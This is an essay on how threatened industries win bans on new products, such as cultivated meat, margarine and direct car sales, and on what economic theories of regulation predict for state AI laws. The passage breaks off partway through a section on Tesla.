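# Incumbent-driven bans on new technologies and what they predict for AI regulation

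## What an incumbent-driven ban is and how to recognise one

American states have long banned or restricted new products at the urging of industries that stood to lose from them. Such laws have covered margarine, ride-hailing, direct sales of cars by their makers and, most recently, cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells in tanks). States are now passing laws on artificial intelligence, and many of the lawmakers behind them cite safety. We can use the older laws to predict something about the newer ones only if we can tell which laws are incumbent-driven.

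Two recent statutes show the difficulty. In 2025 Texas banned the sale of cultivated meat for two years. During the House debate, a colleague asked the bill's House sponsor, Stan Gerdes, whether it aimed to protect the beef industry. Gerdes replied, "The goal of this bill is to protect our agriculture industry." *Original Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Wildtype and UPSIDE Foods, 2025), filed by two cultivated meat producers challenging the ban, quotes the exchange and cites the official video. In July 2026 Illinois imposed duties on developers of frontier models, which are AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's stated purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and it requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes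 the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, as saying that governments had met earlier technologies with safeguards and "not by banning the technology".

The sponsors' words aren't enough to show whom each law protects. The Texas ban looks like protection for ranchers, though its supporters also talked about health. Two of the largest AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Illinois law, which looks like protection for the public.

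### Definitions

An incumbent is a firm, profession or union whose income depends on the way people did things before a new technology arrived. A newcomer is a firm that sells the new technology. In Texas the ranchers are incumbents, while Wildtype, which grows salmon cells, and UPSIDE, which grows chicken cells, are newcomers. AI companies are harder to classify. A lawyer or truck driver would see OpenAI as a newcomer, while a start-up training its first model would see it as an established giant. OpenAI counts as a newcomer here because it sells the new technology. Whether large AI companies can turn rules against smaller ones is a separate question of regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve a regulated industry instead of the public.

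An incumbent-driven ban is a law that forbids or nearly forbids a new product and that passed largely because incumbents sought protection from that product. Anyone can read the statute to check what it forbids, so most of the work in recognising such a ban is establishing why it passed.

Many rules on new products fall short of a ban, and several have applied to UPSIDE's chicken. Before its first sale in 2023, the company needed a grant of inspection from the US Department of Agriculture. This is a licence requirement, which forbids sales until an agency approves them. The department also had to approve the packaging, which describes the contents as "cell-cultivated chicken". A labelling rule like this allows the product to be sold but controls what buyers are told about it. Texas later imposed a moratorium, which is a ban for a fixed time. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* gives 1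 September 2027 as its expiry date. Texas Scorecard reports that if sales resume after that, the label must include a term such as "lab-grown".

A disclosure duty is lighter still. It requires a firm to publish or file information and otherwise leaves it free to trade. Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* consists of such duties, but one provision is closer to a licence. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement covers the company's ownership and contact details, not the model's safety, so "registration" is probably a better word than "licence".

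These categories can blur. A licence whose conditions no newcomer can meet is nearly a ban. A moratorium may outlast the firms it stops. Wildtype and UPSIDE Foods, for example, argue that sales bans threaten the survival of an industry as small and new as theirs. A law should be classified by what a newcomer can lawfully sell once it takes effect, whatever the legislature calls it.

### Four tests of motive

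A protectionist motive is the aim of shielding incumbents from competition rather than preventing harm to the public. Nobody can observe a legislature's motive directly, and its members may have different reasons for supporting the same ban. Four kinds of evidence bear on motive, though each can mislead: what lawmakers said, who lobbied, how well the rule fits the harm, and who is exempt.

Lawmakers' own words are the most direct evidence of motive, but they change with the audience. Senator Charles Perry, who wrote the Texas bill, gave both aims in the statement of intent that opens the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). He warned of disruption to livestock markets and of contamination, and wanted the ban "to protect consumers and support traditional agriculture". The House public health committee's later analysis gave only health reasons, chiefly the danger that microplastics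 might damage human cells. Then Gerdes told the full House that the goal was to protect agriculture. A researcher who read only the committee's analysis would classify the ban as a public health measure. A legislature can easily write down a safety purpose, so an official record that mentions only safety is weak evidence that safety was the only motive.

Lobbying records show which groups supported a ban, but they don't prove that those groups got it passed. The Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2025) shows that two witnesses testified for the ban, both from the Texas & Southwestern Cattle Raisers Association, and that poultry, pork, dairy and sheep producers registered their support. Inferring influence from a match between what a group wanted and what passed is an error that Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, found in research on employers and the American welfare state.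 Texas Eagle Forum and Make Texans Healthy Again, neither of which is a livestock association, also registered in favour, and the bill might have passed with support from groups like these alone.

Fit is how closely a rule's scope, strictness and exemptions match the harm that its supporters say it prevents. *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade*, by the legal scholar Alan Sykes (1999), makes this idea precise by defining regulatory protectionism as any cost disadvantage that a rule puts on outside firms either by discriminating against them or in a way that a genuine regulatory objective does not need. Sykes's main example is Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. European farmers supposedly used no hormones, so the rule cost them little, while American exporters had to track treated animals, separate the carcasses and document it all. The World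 Trade Organization ruled that the ban was not reasonably necessary for health. By contrast, Sykes does not consider a strict limit on car exhaust protectionist if it applies to everyone and no milder rule would clean the air equally well, even though foreign carmakers may pay more per car to comply because they sell fewer cars in that country. A rule that burdens outside firms more therefore fails the test only if that burden is also unnecessary.

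By this standard, the Texas ban has a gap. It prohibits selling cultivated meat or offering it for sale, but restaurants may still give it away, as Wildtype and UPSIDE point out. If microplastics in the meat harm human cells, they also do so when the meat is free.

Poor fit, however, can come from ignorance as easily as from favouritism. Sykes says that regulatory protectionism need not be deliberate, and may arise because regulators failed to see how their rule would affect trade. George Stigler, who founded the modern economic theory of regulation, held by contrast that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference, quoting the economist Roger Noll's argument that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

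Exemptions are the last kind of evidence. A rule that bans a preservative in imported food but permits it in domestic food (another of Sykes's examples) is almost certainly protectionist. The audit duty in Illinois applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the opposite of what one would expect from a law written to keep start-ups out. But exemptions often have other explanations, such as differences in risk or in the cost of enforcement, and comparisons between industries are especially unreliable. Trade law allows challenges on the ground that a government treats, say, beef more harshly than pork, but *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade* (Sykes, 2017) concludes that such comparisons are largely unhelpful for identifying protectionism. That is a reason to doubt the argument that a state must be protecting somebody because it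 regulates AI models but not some other dangerous technology.

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for claims of capture, and it also works well for bans. Whoever makes the claim should state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Showing that the industry gained is not enough. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real capture because they think careless accusations are far more common. One test is rarely enough to establish that a ban was incumbent-driven, but confidence should rise when several tests support the same conclusion. The sponsor's words, the witness list and the loophole for free samples together make Texas a much stronger case than any one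 of them would alone.

### Motive, merit and distortion

We can know the motive behind a law without knowing whether the law is good. If cultivated meat turned out to be poisonous, the Texas ban would protect diners even if it also benefited cattle raisers. An auditing firm might lobby for mandatory AI audits purely to get the fees, and the audits might still catch a dangerous lapse. Conversely, a legislator with no ties to any industry can misjudge a risk and vote for a rule that does more harm than good.

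Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture from weak capture by the effect on the public rather than by the regulator's intent. Under strong capture, a special interest's influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one. Under weak capture, the influence makes a rule worse than it could have been, but the public still gains on balance. They note that a regulator could therefore act wholly in an industry's service and the result could still be only weak capture. In their conclusion, they suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far rarer.

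People worry that protectionism will "distort" AI regulation. A rule is distorted if its scope, strictness or exemptions differ from what the evidence of harm supports, though it may still be worth having. Its scope is distorted if a state restricts AI in the one trade with a powerful professional association and ignores equal risks in a related trade. Its strictness is distorted if incumbents persuade legislators to impose a ban where a disclosure duty would have dealt with the harm, or if AI companies persuade them to require only disclosure where the evidence supported requiring a licence.

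The weak point of this definition is that someone has to judge what the evidence of harm supports. For ordinary products, they can count injuries. The Illinois law targets single incidents in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and past frequencies are a poor guide to events of that size. Reasonable people will disagree about how strict the rules should be even without lobbying. Some of what looks like distortion in AI law will therefore be honest disagreement about risk, and we won't always be able to tell which it is.

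### State power and its federal limits

States have a general power, called the police power, to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. Congress may legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution, although one of these, the power over commerce between states, is very broad. Congress had enacted no significant AI legislation by March 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), while 38 states adopted AI laws in 2025.

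When Congress does act, federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This is called preemption, and the term also applies when a state overrides city law. Illinois preempted its cities by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides federal preemption into express and implied. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. Federal poultry law, for example, bars states from adding their own ingredient requirements, and UPSIDE argues that this clause already overrides the Texas ban as it applies to cultivated chicken. The proposed Great American AI Act also uses express preemption. As Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes it, the act would block state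 regulation aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years, but leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use the models.

Preemption is implied when Congress wrote no preemption clause, or none that covers the case, and courts infer from the federal law's structure and purpose that it displaces state law. Courts may find field preemption where federal rules are so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states, as they have for nuclear safety. They may find conflict preemption where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

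Preemption also differs in which state rules it removes. Floor preemption, which many federal environmental laws use, removes weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones standing, while ceiling preemption removes the stricter ones. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a floor lets states and courts go on correcting a standard that turns out too lax, whereas a ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, and that institution may have poor information or be captured itself. Verchick and Mendelson (2009), in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, observe that regulated firms have often sought preemption because one national rule is cheaper to learn and follow than many. A state could keep a protectionist ban under a federal floor, since a ban is about as strict as a rule can be, but a federal ceiling would remove the ban along with any strict rule that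 the evidence did support.

The last limit on states is the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has not acted. Courts interpret Congress's power over interstate commerce as forbidding states to discriminate against that commerce or burden it unduly. Wildtype and UPSIDE also rely on this doctrine, arguing that Texas set out to protect its ranchers from an industry based entirely in other states.

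## Why threatened industries can win bans: the economic theories

Legislatures sometimes protect an industry by banning a rival product that people want to buy. Such a ban hurts the product's customers as well as its makers, and the customers usually have far more votes than the protected industry. Since the 1960s, economists have offered several explanations for why these bans pass. They disagree about what a minority needs to win: organisation, votes, money, a respectable cause, or a hold on political power. The disagreement matters for AI because AI developers are often much richer than the firms and professions they threaten.

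### A ban that costs more than it saves

Suppose a new product would take sales from 1,000 producers of an old one. A ban would save each producer $50,000 a year, or $50 million in total. It would also cost 10 million consumers $8 a year each in higher prices, or $80 million. Society would be $30 million a year worse off, and the losers would outnumber the winners by 10,000 to one.

The ban would fail in a referendum if everyone understood it and voted in their own interest. But an evening spent studying the bill is probably worth more than $8 to a consumer, and one letter to a legislator is very unlikely to change the result. A producer with $50,000 at stake will study the bill, travel to the capital and remember how the local legislator voted. If legislators hear from most of the producers and almost none of the consumers, the ban can pass.

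In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained why the consumers don't organise. Everyone in a group benefits when the group gets its way, including those who did nothing, so each member does best by letting the others do the work. Olson argued that groups overcome this problem only if they are small, if someone can force members to contribute, or if contributors get something that others don't.

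This complicates the example, because 1,000 producers aren't a small group. Suppose a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of a ban by 20 percentage points. That is worth $10 million a year to the producers together, so they ought to pay for it. But a single producer who gives $2,000 raises the chance by only about 0.02 points, which is worth $10 a year to that producer. Groups that organise without help are usually much smaller. Olson cited figures showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members.

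Larger groups need to offer their members services in return for dues. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals, conferences and help against malpractice suits, and Olson saw the association's political power as a by-product of these services. We should therefore expect the 1,000 producers to win if they already pay dues to an association for other reasons, and to struggle if they have to start one.

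Adding one newcomer that would lose $60 million a year in profit under the ban raises the net loss to society from $30 million to $90 million, but the political effect is larger. A $2 million campaign that cut the chance of a ban by 20 percentage points would be worth $12 million a year to the newcomer, so it will pay for the campaign even if no one else contributes. Olson called such a firm a "group of one" and had little doubt that it would act. Consumers still do nothing, but they benefit from its lobbying. If the $60 million were instead split among 6,000 small sellers, at $10,000 each, they would face the same problem as the producers, probably without an established association to solve it.

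The newcomer can still lose despite its larger stake. The $60 million may be a forecast rather than money it already earns. The newcomer may also employ few people in the state, while the 1,000 producers live and vote in many districts.

The same arithmetic can also help companies defeat good rules. OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics* describes a hypothetical pollution rule that would cost ten large companies $8 million each. Even if the cleaner air were worth far more than $80 million in total, each citizen might gain only a dollar or so, and the companies could well block the rule. These theories give as much reason to worry that AI developers will block a useful safety law as that a threatened profession will obtain a useless ban, so they are not a general case against regulation.

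### Why an industry wants a ban rather than cash

George Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he asked what an organised industry would want from the state. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it.

Most industries would rather have the power to keep out rivals, fix prices or suppress substitutes than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. In Stigler's example of oil refining, import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year, though the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Butter producers, similarly, wanted to suppress margarine. A ban on a new product is an extreme form of this protection.

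Industries offer legislators votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and fundraising work, in return for favours. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent. Voters who mildly disapprove of such favours won't make up for the lost support at the next election, because few of them will have noticed the refusals.

Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Trucks competed best over short distances, so Stigler expected railways to push for tight limits where their average haul was short. Across 48 states, the limit for four-wheeled trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul. Limits were also higher where farmers had more trucks and where roads were better. These three factors explained half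 of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The result for roads is hard to attribute to industry influence alone, because a state that cared only about damage to its highways would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones.

More telling evidence came from Texas and Louisiana. Both limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so didn't compete with the railway. Road wear doesn't explain the difference, because a heavy load wears out a road equally in either case.

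Stigler's work on occupational licensing suggests that powerful opponents can prevent or delay it. In the licensed occupations he examined, an average of about 40% of members worked for an employer, compared with almost 90% in the unlicensed ones. Employers would have to pay the higher wages that licensing brings, and they have the means to resist it. Vets, whose main customers were livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with more livestock per rural resident. However, the statistical evidence was weak. More than half of the estimated effects of an occupation's size and concentration in cities on its date of licensing were not statistically significant.

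### What limits an industry's winnings

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) put consumers back into the politician's calculation. In Peltzman's model, a politician's support rises with the industry's profit and falls with the price consumers pay. Profit barely changes near its maximum, so a small cut from the profit-maximising price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. The politician therefore won't give the industry everything it wants.

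By this reasoning, a complete and permanent ban should be unusual. A politician can usually gain more support from a tax, a licence or a temporary ban, which gives the industry part of what it wants and harms consumers less. A ban makes most sense while the product is so new that few voters would miss it, and it should become harder to pass once millions of people use it.

Peltzman later added that a rule can protect the public and still favour established firms. His examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), include the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators.

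Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, modelled politics as a contest in which each group's influence depends partly on how well it produces pressure. Deadweight cost, the value a policy destroys rather than transfers, is important in his model. In the example without the newcomer, the ban transfers $50 million from consumers to producers and destroys $30 million. If the consumers' loss rose to $150 million, they would have more reason to resist, but the producers would have no more reason to fight for the ban.

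Becker concluded that higher deadweight costs weaken the groups that gain from a policy and strengthen those that lose from it. Very wasteful bans should therefore be hard to pass and keep, while a rule that prevents a real harm has a political advantage, since its supporters gain more than its opponents lose. But waste holds back a ban only if somebody feels the loss enough to act on it. If the 10 million consumers lost $150 million a year, each would lose $15, which most of them still wouldn't notice, though the newcomer would notice its own loss.

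### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few legislators can win public support for a law by saying that 1,000 producers want another $50,000 each. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how they avoid making that argument. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down competitors for a day. Regulators are also content with the laws because they are easy to administer.

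Yandle had joined the government expecting to teach regulators economics. He was surprised to find that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He came to believe that industry and labour wanted protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that they got it most often when the public was already worried about a problem that a rule would supposedly solve.

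A moral or safety argument also changes how consumers in the example see the ban. Parents who believe the new product is dangerous no longer count the ban as an $8 loss, and may campaign for it themselves. They and the threatened industry don't need to coordinate or like each other. The Texas ban on cultivated meat, backed by livestock associations and a health group, had the mix of supporters Yandle would expect. The health worries may still be sincere, since the Baptists in Yandle's theory believe their own arguments.

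Yandle also listed changes that can break up such coalitions, including migration, shifts in the prices of labour and materials, and new information about what a rule costs. Technology can also make the protected business less attractive than the one the rules forbid. AT&T, for example, had a telephone monopoly but was barred from newer fields. As microwave, computer and satellite technology made those fields more promising, the monopoly became less worth defending. Incumbents may therefore abandon a ban once they want to use the new technology themselves.

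The theory is less useful for predicting which moral arguments will succeed. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, found that the successful arguments varied greatly from one administration to another. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that Yandle's 1983 account leaves out voters. Yandle later called it a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

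### Protecting income or protecting power

Other economists have asked why whole countries fail to adopt technologies that would make them richer. One answer is that people block them to protect their income. In *Choosing Not To Grow*, Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1992) modelled an economy in which some people spend their early careers learning one technology and later earn more as managers who use it. Their pay depends on hiring young workers, and a newer technology would draw those workers away. The skilled therefore vote to make new technologies prohibitively expensive, while the young vote to allow them. The economy either keeps growing or stagnates, depending on how many people have old skills at the start. In this model, people with threatened skills can win by outnumbering their opponents, so they don't need to be a small, well-organised group.

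The published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), describes a long cycle in which successful innovators become incumbents and get the next technologies prohibited. In the model, innovation resumes only as those incumbents leave the economy.

In *Monopoly Rights*, Parente and Prescott (1999) modelled groups that control an input, such as labour, which every firm using a particular production process must buy. They calculated that ending such monopolies could roughly triple a country's output, whereas earlier studies put the loss from monopoly at a few percent at most. Their estimate shows how large the damage could be but doesn't measure any actual case. Postrel, in *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are*, gives an example from early twentieth-century India, where strikes stopped textile mills from giving each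 worker more looms and steep tariffs kept out the foreign cloth that would have undercut the mills. American states can't impose tariffs on each other's goods, so a threatened group there has more reason to seek a ban on selling the new product than on making it.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, saw a problem with explanations based on income. A group strong enough to block a technology could instead let it in and tax it. In the example with the newcomer, the ban is worth $50 million to the producers and costs the newcomer $60 million, so both would be better off if the newcomer paid the producers a $55 million tax instead. They argued that new technology can also change who holds power. A group that expects to lose power can't rely on collecting the tax later, so it blocks the technology now.

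Their model has a monopolist who also controls the government. In slightly simplified notation, the monopolist blocks the newcomer if

(q − s)R + P − sT > C

where q is the chance of keeping power after blocking the technology and s is the chance of keeping power after allowing it. R is what holding power is worth apart from this market, P is the profit from the old technology, T is the tax that the monopolist could take from the newcomer, and C is the cost of blocking.

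Let P be $50 million, T $55 million and R $100 million. If the monopolist is certain to keep power either way, q and s are both 1 and the left side is −$5 million, so the monopolist allows the technology. If allowing it cuts the chance of keeping power to 80%, the left side rises to $26 million, and the monopolist blocks the technology if doing so costs less than that. A monopolist certain to keep power would also block a newcomer that was only slightly better than the incumbent and could pay just $45 million in tax, if blocking cost less than $5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that secure rulers have no reason to block progress therefore holds only when the new technology is sufficiently better than the old.

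Acemoglu and Robinson drew their evidence from nineteenth-century Europe. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway track and Germany 5,856 km, but Russia had only 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners in all four places stood to lose income from industrialisation. Those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and did not try to stop industrialisation, while the ruling elites in Russia and the Habsburg empire saw industry as a threat to their rule. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation for this difference speculative, and four cases are too few to rule out others. In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they argued that elites are unlikely to block development when they face strong political competition or are highly entrenched.

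American product bans look more like attempts to protect income than political power, since sales of cultivated salmon would be unlikely to cost Texas ranchers their influence over the state. Still, power may help explain why incumbents prefer a ban to compensation. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Inefficient Redistribution* argues that farmers may choose wasteful forms of support because these keep people in farming, who will then vote to defend the support in future. By the same reasoning, if the 1,000 producers took the $55 million and retired, no producers would be left to lobby for another payment the next year.

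### Can these theories be wrong?

With this many mechanisms, we can explain almost any result afterwards. We can attribute a ban's passage to a small group's large stakes, and its failure to organised opponents or too high a deadweight cost. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one available but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. Another retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the faults of Stigler's article. Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, similarly complains that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once", with some accounts explaining events by the accommodation of political losers and others by revolution.

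The theories may also predict too many bans. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* discusses economist Gordon Tullock's puzzle that the losses from contests over government favours seemed smaller than expected. Tullock suggested that political accountability and free-riding within interest groups discourage people from seeking these favours. Most new products never face a ban, so checking the theories only against famous bans will make them look more accurate than they are.

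The theories predict who will lobby for a ban and who will be exempt from it, and we can check those predictions separately from whether the bill passes. If unorganised consumers led the campaign and the threatened industry stayed out of it, the ban would be hard to explain with either Olson's or Stigler's theory. Exemptions should also depend more on whether a product competes with the threatened industry than on how much harm it does, as they did for trucks in Texas and Louisiana.

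These theories can also predict which groups within an industry will want protection. According to OpenStax, most American tyre companies did not welcome a tariff on Chinese tyres, because they imported tyres themselves. The United Steelworkers union lobbied hard for the tariff after 5,000 tyre jobs disappeared in five years. The same reasoning suggests that a firm able to use AI may oppose a ban that its own employees support.

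Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested the idea across countries by comparing new technologies that competed with a close predecessor to those that didn't. Only the first group has incumbents with a reason to lobby. As the theory implies, political institutions that affect how easily lobbies can erect barriers made more difference to the spread of that group.

The theories don't specify how many campaign dollars offset a thousand angry voters, so they are better at predicting who will support or oppose a ban than which side will win.

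### When the newcomers are richer

Olson's theory implies that a few rich AI developers will organise easily and that bans on their products will rarely pass unopposed. It also predicts that professions with strong associations will still fight the developers, while scattered workers without an association will get little of what they want. Olson thought that individual industries have disproportionate power over matters specific to them, but not over questions that divide the whole country, where they face other large organised groups. Developers should therefore have more success with technical provisions that few people follow than with issues that voters argue about.

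Stigler wrote that numbers, wealth and ease of organisation help an industry's opponents as much as the industry itself. Under his theory, rich newcomers should therefore defeat many bans. But politicians also want votes, and an occupation with members in every district can offer votes that a technology developer with a few offices can't. Stigler would also expect developers to seek rules that keep out later entrants, a strategy related to what economists call raising rivals' costs.

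Peltzman's model suggests compromises such as licences, disclosure duties and limits on particular uses, with outright bans becoming less likely as more voters rely on AI. Becker gives a further reason to expect this, since banning a more productive technology destroys more value and provokes more resistance. The protection that survives should be narrow and have a fairly low economic cost. If AI causes serious harm, though, strict rules also become more likely under Becker's model, because their supporters would gain a lot from preventing that harm.

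Wealth is a weaker defence against the coalitions that Yandle described. A developer can outspend a professional association, but that doesn't address a parent's fear that a product is dangerous. We should expect threatened occupations to rely more on safety arguments when they can't match developers' money, and developers to look for moral allies of their own, such as patients who can't otherwise get care. Wealth also doesn't help much against the monopolies that Parente and Prescott studied, because even a very rich company has to obtain a professional's signature if the law requires one.

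Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a newcomer's wealth gives governments more to tax, which is a reason to let the technology in, but can also buy influence that threatens the people in office. If this is right, some of the resistance to AI should come from politicians who fear AI companies' power, even where no threatened occupation is lobbying. Outright blocking should also be less likely in states with strong political competition.

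In Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model, support for a ban on AI would depend on how many people have skills that AI makes less valuable. If there are enough of them, they can outvote a rich industry without organising. If AI developers win, the cycle in the model implies that they will later try to ban technologies that threaten to replace their own.

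## Margarine and direct car sales: what two long-lived restrictions show

Economic theory can suggest why a threatened industry might win a ban, but it is less useful for predicting how long the ban will last. Two American restrictions show how long that can be. The dairy industry kept yellow margarine illegal in some states until 1967, and car dealers still benefit from mid-twentieth-century laws that stop carmakers from selling directly to the public. Dairy producers attacked margarine soon after it arrived, whereas car dealers won most of their laws decades before the founding of Tesla, the newcomer those laws now hinder.

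### Margarine from 1873 to 1967

Margarine reached the American market in 1873 as a cheaper substitute for butter, according to Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*. National Geographic reports that 37 American companies were making it within a decade or so. Margarine is naturally whitish, so makers dyed it yellow to look like butter.

Some states soon banned margarine. New York did so in 1884, but its highest court struck the law down a year later in *People v. Marx*, finding that it protected dairy producers from cheaper competition. Pennsylvania passed a similar ban in 1885, and the US Supreme Court upheld a seller's conviction under it in *Powell v. Pennsylvania* (1888). The seller had marked the packages "Oleomargarine Butter", and the buyer knew they did not contain dairy butter. The trial court had refused to hear the seller's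 evidence that the product was wholesome. The Supreme Court reasoned that the legislature should decide whether the public needed a complete ban to protect it from fraud and unhealthy food.

After heavy lobbying by the dairy industry, Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound in 1886 and charged annual licence fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. In *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania* (1898), the Supreme Court held that by taxing margarine, Congress had recognised it as a lawful article of trade. Pennsylvania therefore could not stop people from importing it from another state and selling it in the original package, although it could still ban local production.

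States had more success with rules about colour. In *Plumley v. Massachusetts* (1894), the Court had allowed Massachusetts to ban yellow margarine, including imports from other states. By 1900, thirty states had outlawed artificial yellow colouring, according to Mental Floss's *The Surprisingly Interesting History of Margarine*. A few required margarine to be dyed pink, which was nearly a ban because hardly anyone would buy pink margarine. The Court struck down New Hampshire's pink rule on the same day it decided *Schollenberger*.

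In 1902 Congress raised the tax on artificially coloured margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent, one-fortieth as much. Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a separate yellow dye. A 1948 advertisement shows a brand that came with a "color berry" for colouring it at home.

President Truman signed the repeal of the federal margarine tax on 16 March 1950. American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2026) notes that this put yellow margarine on an equal footing with butter for the first time in 64 years, counting from the 1886 act. States had their own colour bans, and Wisconsin, a leading dairy state, was the last to lift its ban, in 1967.

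### Fraud or competition?

Fraud was a real problem because a grocer could cut yellow margarine from an unmarked tub and sell it at full price as butter, and buyers would struggle to tell the difference. Many people also distrusted how margarine was made, although American Heritage describes the process as fairly harmless by the standards of meatpacking plants. Distillations' *Butter-in-Law* (2014) attributes margarine's treatment to both public distrust of processed food and a fearful butter industry. This resembles the alliance of sincere believers and self-interested producers that Yandle described.

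However, the rules were poorly suited to preventing fraud. Pennsylvania's ban applied even to packages that nobody could have mistaken for butter, and the 1902 tax applied to yellow margarine even if the maker labelled it clearly. Butter makers could still dye pale winter butter yellow. If artificial colour deceived buyers about quality, it did so in butter too. Labelling and inspection would have prevented most of the fraud with much less harm to people who wanted cheap margarine.

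Historians have mostly attributed the laws to the dairy lobby. The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller's *Public Choice at the Dawn of the Special Interest State* (1989) treats the 1886 act as an early example of an organised industry obtaining federal legislation against a rival. Dupré's *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (1999) uses interest-group theory to compare the history of margarine regulation in the United States and Canada. Canada banned margarine outright from 1886 to 1948, except between 1917 and 1923, and Quebec still prohibited yellow colouring when Dupré wrote.

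Dishonest grocers could pass off margarine as butter in either country, so fraud alone doesn't easily explain why Canada was so much stricter than the United States. But the two countries also differ in their constitutions, farming and consumers, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference came from lobbying. The American evidence on fit and exemptions makes a protectionist motive likely, though many supporters probably did worry about fraud.

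### Dealer laws before Tesla

Early carmakers sold through factory-owned stores, travelling salesmen, department stores and independent dealers. As sales grew, they came to rely on franchised dealers, which are independent businesses with a contract to sell a particular make. This saved manufacturers from financing the shops themselves.

By the 1930s the contracts strongly favoured the manufacturers. *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and the Politics of Crony Capitalism* (Crane, 2015) describes how General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the market while most dealers were small local firms. Henry Ford allegedly made dealers buy cars they couldn't sell by threatening to cut off future supplies. A Senate committee reported in 1956 that manufacturers could typically end a franchise at will and had no duty to supply any cars.

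Dealers asked Congress for help and got little. In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission found some abuses, but it also found that pressure from manufacturers had created intense competition among dealers, which benefited buyers. It accused dealers of padding and fixing prices. A 1956 federal law let dealers sue manufacturers who acted in bad faith, but dealers won more from the states. All 50 eventually regulated the franchise relationship, and many stopped manufacturers from opening their own showrooms that could undercut dealers.

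Lawmakers were open about whom they were protecting. Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, finds no sign of concern for consumers in these statutes. But the statutes protected small firms from powerful suppliers that had persuaded them to invest in a brand, and were not incumbent-driven bans on a new technology. Protecting those firms was a reasonable aim, even if a ban on factory stores was a crude way to achieve it.

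### How the laws came to be used against Tesla

Tesla began selling its Model S electric car in 2012 and chose not to use dealers. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that dealers couldn't promote electric cars without undermining their main business of selling petrol cars. Dealers also make much of their profit from servicing, which electric cars need less of. Consumer Reports sent secret shoppers to 85 dealerships that stocked electric cars. Staff at 13 discouraged the shoppers from buying one, and staff at 35 recommended a petrol car instead.

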